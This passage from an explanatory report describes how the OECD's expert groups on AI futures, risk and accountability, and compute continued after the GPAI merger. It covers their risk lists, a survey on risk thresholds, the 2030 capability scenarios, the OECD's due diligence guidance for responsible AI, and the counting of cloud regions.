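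Deciding by consensus risks favouring subjects on which nobody disagrees. Red lines were the most contentious of the three proposals of November 2024, because they would have required governments to consider what to prohibit. Agentic AI became a ministerial priority, and the work on it began with definitions. Beginning there is weak evidence of political caution, though, because the experts had asked for definitions first.

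Participants have published little on the question. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, which DeMello wrote for the research firm of an expert who attended the November 2024 meetings, describes the merger as an effort to consolidate initiatives and resources. The closest thing to a complaint is the futures group's request for a way to handle disagreement. The names of those who made the request are not public because the group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not reveal who said it.

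So far, former GPAI experts seem to have received less from the merger than they were offered. The concept note offered them a part in publications that governments approve. But the trajectories paper by Hobbs and colleagues lists only OECD staff as authors and the experts in its acknowledgements, and governments do not endorse its conclusions.

Losing control of the text probably weakened the experts more than losing their votes did, because governments had always made the final decision on the work plan. If experts could attach a signed dissent to a report, they would regain some of that control without having a veto.

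## The groups on AI futures, risk and accountability, and compute

The groups on AI futures, risk and accountability, and compute all came from ONE AI, and each continued to work on the same subject after July 2024. The merger changed which officials reviewed the futures group's work. The risk group's largest project stayed with the OECD committees that had started it.

### AI futures: from 125 ideas to 30

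The futures group has the widest remit of the three. In the group's 2023 founding note, the OECD asked for advice on likely milestones in advanced AI, medium- and long-term benefits and risks, policies to shape them, and good practice in AI safety. The OECD also asked the group to consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities.

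The OECD's AI team runs the group with the organisation's Strategic Foresight Unit, which studies alternative futures for the Secretary-General's office. The group's co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi of IBM; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. All three held the role when the group started and still held it in March 2025.

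The group's 54 founding members came from at least 21 countries, according to OECD (2023), and it had more than 65 members a year later. It held seven meetings between July 2023 and March 2025, about 15 weeks apart on average instead of the planned six to eight, and did much of its work through surveys and comments on drafts.

In its first year, the group identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options. It then helped the OECD to pick ten of each for a report published in November 2024, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. The blog post OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists them as follows (the rows are not matched):

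| Benefits | Risks | Policy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyber threats | Set clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Restrict or ban harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races between competitors | Require disclosure |
| Progress on problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Manage risk throughout a system's life |
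| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Curb competitive races |
| Better information | Incidents in critical systems | Invest in safety research |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Prepare workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | Empower civil society |
| Empowered citizens | Opacity and weak accountability | Prevent concentration of power |
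| Transparent institutions | Greater inequality | Target specific benefits |

The group drew up the longer lists through research, discussion and a survey of members, according to the OECD's summary of its June 2024 meeting. The summary does not explain how the ten priorities in each category were chosen, so readers cannot tell whether an item had broad support or only just made the list. Nearly half of the benefits became priorities, compared with only 15% of the policy options.

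The lists don't include probabilities. Inequality appears under both benefits and risks, because AI could reduce it if people share the gains widely, or increase it if rich countries and individuals get the best access. Estimates of economic growth range from a 1–7% rise in global GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if AGI arrives. The Strategic Foresight Unit planned an experiment with the forecasting company Hypermind to estimate the probabilities of such outcomes. It would compare the experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records who don't necessarily know much about AI.

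Members disagreed about how much attention AGI deserved. At the June 2024 meeting, some wanted a separate workstream on how governments should prepare in case it arrived by 2027. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, and one argued that large technology companies often promote it to attract funding. Another member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically but familiar problems remain, such as AI systems making things up.

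### The survey on risk thresholds

Some members also wanted to examine risk thresholds. A threshold is a value, such as an amount of computing power used in training, that triggers extra rules or precautions once an AI system passes it. Critics consider the existing compute thresholds arbitrary.

After the June meeting, the co-chairs and the Secretariat opened a public consultation on the subject, which drew 45 participants. The OECD also surveyed 166 experts from ONE AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Eunseo Dana Choi of the Secretariat presented preliminary results to the futures group on 14 November 2024.

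According to the OECD, participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, and said that outsiders should be able to verify them and authorities to enforce them. They also identified three obstacles:

- the people setting the thresholds may have conflicts of interest;
- nobody has reliable methods for estimating risks or assessing what a model can do;
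- experts disagree about what should happen when a system crosses a threshold.

The second obstacle is the most serious, because outsiders cannot verify compliance with a threshold that nobody can measure. Training compute is a popular threshold largely because it is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

At the meeting, participants compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense if risk rises sharply above a certain speed. If risk rises gradually, any cut-off is harder to justify. Some experts also separated two questions that a threshold tends to combine: how much risk a system poses, which is a matter of evidence, and how much risk society should accept, which is a matter of values.

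The findings are a useful list of issues but weak evidence of how strongly experts agree. The OECD's summary of the preliminary results gives no percentages. It also describes the experts as coming from ONE AI and does not mention the MEG, so the survey may have missed much of the new community.

### Scenarios for 2030

The November meeting was the group's first after the merger. It had the same co-chairs and format as the June meeting, but the visitors were now GPAI's delegates and the wider expert community instead of AIGO's delegates and the rest of ONE AI.

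After hearing Harayama's three proposals, participants turned to building scenarios, which they considered the group's particular strength. They settled on scenarios of what AI may be able to do and scenarios of its effects on areas such as healthcare, education or energy.

Schönstein presented a plan for the first kind on 17 March 2025, at the seventh meeting, the latest for which the OECD lists a summary. He proposed four scenarios for 2035, ranging from a plateau to transformative advances, and wanted to assess how likely each one was and what it would mean for policy.

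Participants generally liked the approach, according to OECD (2025), but several objected that the scenarios differed only in how capable AI became. They said the future would also depend on how reliable AI systems were, who controlled them, how widely people used them and how governments regulated them. Others replied that scenarios with too many variables would be impossible to compare. One proposal was to start with technical capabilities and add the social context later. Experts also warned that AI could advance too fast for a 2035 target to be much use to policymakers, and the group agreed to consider earlier dates as well.

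The meeting also planned a sub-group on agentic AI. This sub-group may have become the Expert Group on Agentic AI, which the OECD later credited with developing its paper on the subject.

Hobbs and colleagues published the scenarios in February 2026 in the trajectories paper. They interviewed nine experts, including Russell, and the futures group then reviewed the draft scenarios. The authors say they refined the scenarios in response but don't list the changes, so the best evidence of the group's influence is how closely the paper follows the March discussion. It looks ahead to 2030 instead of 2035 and concentrates on the capabilities of the most advanced systems. It also drops Schönstein's aim of giving probabilities, because the authors considered the future too uncertain.

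The four scenarios describe AI in 2030:

- **Progress Stalls.** AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it makes unpredictable errors and needs detailed instructions and checking.
- **Progress Slows.** AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. People still review its important decisions.
- **Progress Continues.** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with only general direction.
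- **Progress Accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities and can pursue broad goals on its own. Robots still largely lag behind people.

To make the scenarios more concrete, the paper extended a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take. This length had been doubling about every seven months. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was 2 hours 17 minutes for software tasks at a 50% success rate, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The paper's text gives 217 minutes, apparently by mistake, since its own table has the correct 137.

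Progress Continues assumes that the doubling continues at the same rate. Progress Stalls assumes one more doubling and then a plateau at about four and a half hours. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in Progress Accelerates each takes 10% less time. The authors call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". With 30% instead, the Progress Accelerates scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% it would arrive in 2034.

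The paper's projection is also more ambitious than it sounds, because the paper defines a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. That is about 18 weeks of work for someone working 40 hours a week.

Measured progress has since overtaken the Progress Stalls scenario and is also ahead of Progress Continues, which implies that AI would be able to complete software tasks of under six hours by May 2026. That month, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours.

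The merger mainly changed who reviewed the futures group's work. In June 2024, the Secretariat planned to send the draft report on benefits and risks to AIGO before publication. For the trajectories paper, GPAI's delegates provided comments instead. The experts' role seems to have changed little, and the paper's acknowledgements still refer to them as members of the "OECD.AI network of experts". The paper also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to a summary published alongside OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

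### Risk and accountability: guidance for companies

The group on risk and accountability is larger than the futures group, with over 100 representatives of governments, businesses, workers and civil society. In June 2024, its co-chairs included Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology.

The group began with the problem that governments and standards bodies have produced many frameworks for managing AI risk, and a company that works in several countries may have to follow more than one. The OECD's page *AI Risk & Accountability* describes the group's task as making the leading frameworks more compatible and promoting accountability for harm. An earlier OECD report, *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, set out a general framework for managing risks throughout an AI system's life.

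The group's work then contributed to a much more detailed document, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD published it on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means finding and dealing with the harm that a company might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its business partners. The guidance applies the OECD's existing standards for multinational companies to AI. It covers three types of business: suppliers of data, money or computing power; developers and operators of AI systems; and companies in any industry that use them.

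OECD (2026) sets out six steps. Suppose a retailer buys an AI tool to screen job applications, and the developer trained the tool on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The retailer could apply the steps as follows:

1. **Build responsible conduct into policies and management.** It makes a manager responsible for AI in recruitment and includes its standards in the contract with the developer.
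2. **Identify and assess harm.** It tests whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than similar men, and consults applicants and workers' representatives.
3. **Stop, prevent or reduce the harm.** It suspends the tool and presses the developer to correct it.
4. **Track the results.** It repeats the test after the correction and at regular intervals.
5. **Communicate.** It explains what it found and what it did.
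6. **Help to put things right.** It reconsiders the women whom the tool wrongly rejected.

The steps can overlap, and companies are meant to keep repeating them. For each step, the guidance refers to related provisions in other frameworks, so the retailer can see which work it has already done. The OECD found that the other frameworks contain less on consulting the people affected and putting harm right. These two parts matter most to the rejected applicants.

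The guidance allows for differences in resources. Smaller companies can share the cost of due diligence through industry schemes, and a company with hundreds of AI systems may be able to consult people about individual products only when the risk is high.

In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the guidance's focus on risk but was disappointed that it "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The OECD says it chose a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the guidance would not go out of date. The guidance does mention some specific harms, such as poor conditions for workers who label data. But the OECD could have included a fuller list and updated it regularly, which would have helped companies with little experience of AI know which risks to look for.

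The guidance is voluntary, but the OECD says it can inform the decisions of National Contact Points. Governments that support the OECD's standards for multinational companies maintain these contact points, which consider alleged breaches of the standards. Australia's contact point (AusNCP) reported in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that an online tool for comparing the guidance with national frameworks was due in mid-2026.

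### Does the guidance count as GPAI work?

The guidance counts as GPAI work if that term covers anything to which the merged expert community contributes, because the risk group belongs to that community. It does not count if the term covers only work that GPAI's members oversee and approve. Two OECD working parties, AIGO and the Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct, jointly supervised the guidance. Their parent bodies, the Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee, approved it on 26 January 2026. The foreword credits the "OECD.AI Expert Group on Risk & Accountability" and does not mention GPAI.

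The second definition fits the concept note better, because the note gives the Plenary power to approve the partnership's reports. Under that definition, the guidance is OECD work by experts who also advise GPAI.

The timing probably explains the arrangement. In May 2024, two months before the merger, ministers instructed the Digital Policy Committee to develop practical guidance through AIGO. The project also had to fit the OECD's standards for multinational companies, which are outside GPAI's field, so transferring it to the Plenary would have been awkward. So the merger did not put all the experts' work under one authority. Countries that belong to GPAI but not the OECD had an equal say over the trajectories paper in the Plenary, but not over the guidance, which companies in their own markets may follow.

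### Compute: counting cloud regions

The compute group helps governments measure the computing power available for AI in their countries. In June 2024, members of the futures group gave one reason for doing so, which is that some parts of the world have enormous computing resources and others almost none. One member also suggested that compute providers could act like banks, which suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

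The OECD's 2023 blueprint divided national compute planning into capacity, effectiveness and resilience. The newer method described in the OECD's *AI Compute* mainly addresses capacity. It uses public information to find the major cloud companies' "cloud regions", the physical hubs where they keep their equipment. It then counts the hubs with hardware designed for AI in each location and categorises each economy by what is available there.

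This method can cover many countries without requiring confidential data from companies, but a count of hubs gives little indication of how much computing power each one contains.

A simple count of cloud regions with AI chips would rank a country with two regions, both owned by foreign companies, above a country with one region much larger than those two combined. It would give a zero to a country with no such regions, even if its government owned a powerful supercomputer and its companies rented AI chips abroad. The count would also not show the first country's dependence on foreign owners, which matters for resilience. The results are therefore best read as a measure of one kind of local supply, and a government would need other data before deciding whether to build more.

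The group was called "AI Compute and Climate" in June 2024. Its page now calls it the Expert Group on AI Compute, while the OECD.AI website menu has an entry for "AI Compute and the Environment". The page still presents environmental impact as part of the subject, but its description of the group's task mentions only computing capacity. The group may have narrowed its work, or the OECD may simply have shortened the name.

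### The other themes on OECD.AI

The OECD's menu lists 14 themes. Ten correspond to the expert groups of June 2024, six from ONE AI and four from GPAI. The other four are generative AI, AI in government, AI and health, and a programme on work, innovation, productivity and skills.

A theme can appear on this menu without having an active group. The programme on work and skills, for example, is a set of OECD projects. A group may also be active even if it has no recent meeting summaries. The futures group's latest listed summary dates from March 2025, but its members probably reviewed the trajectories scenarios after that.
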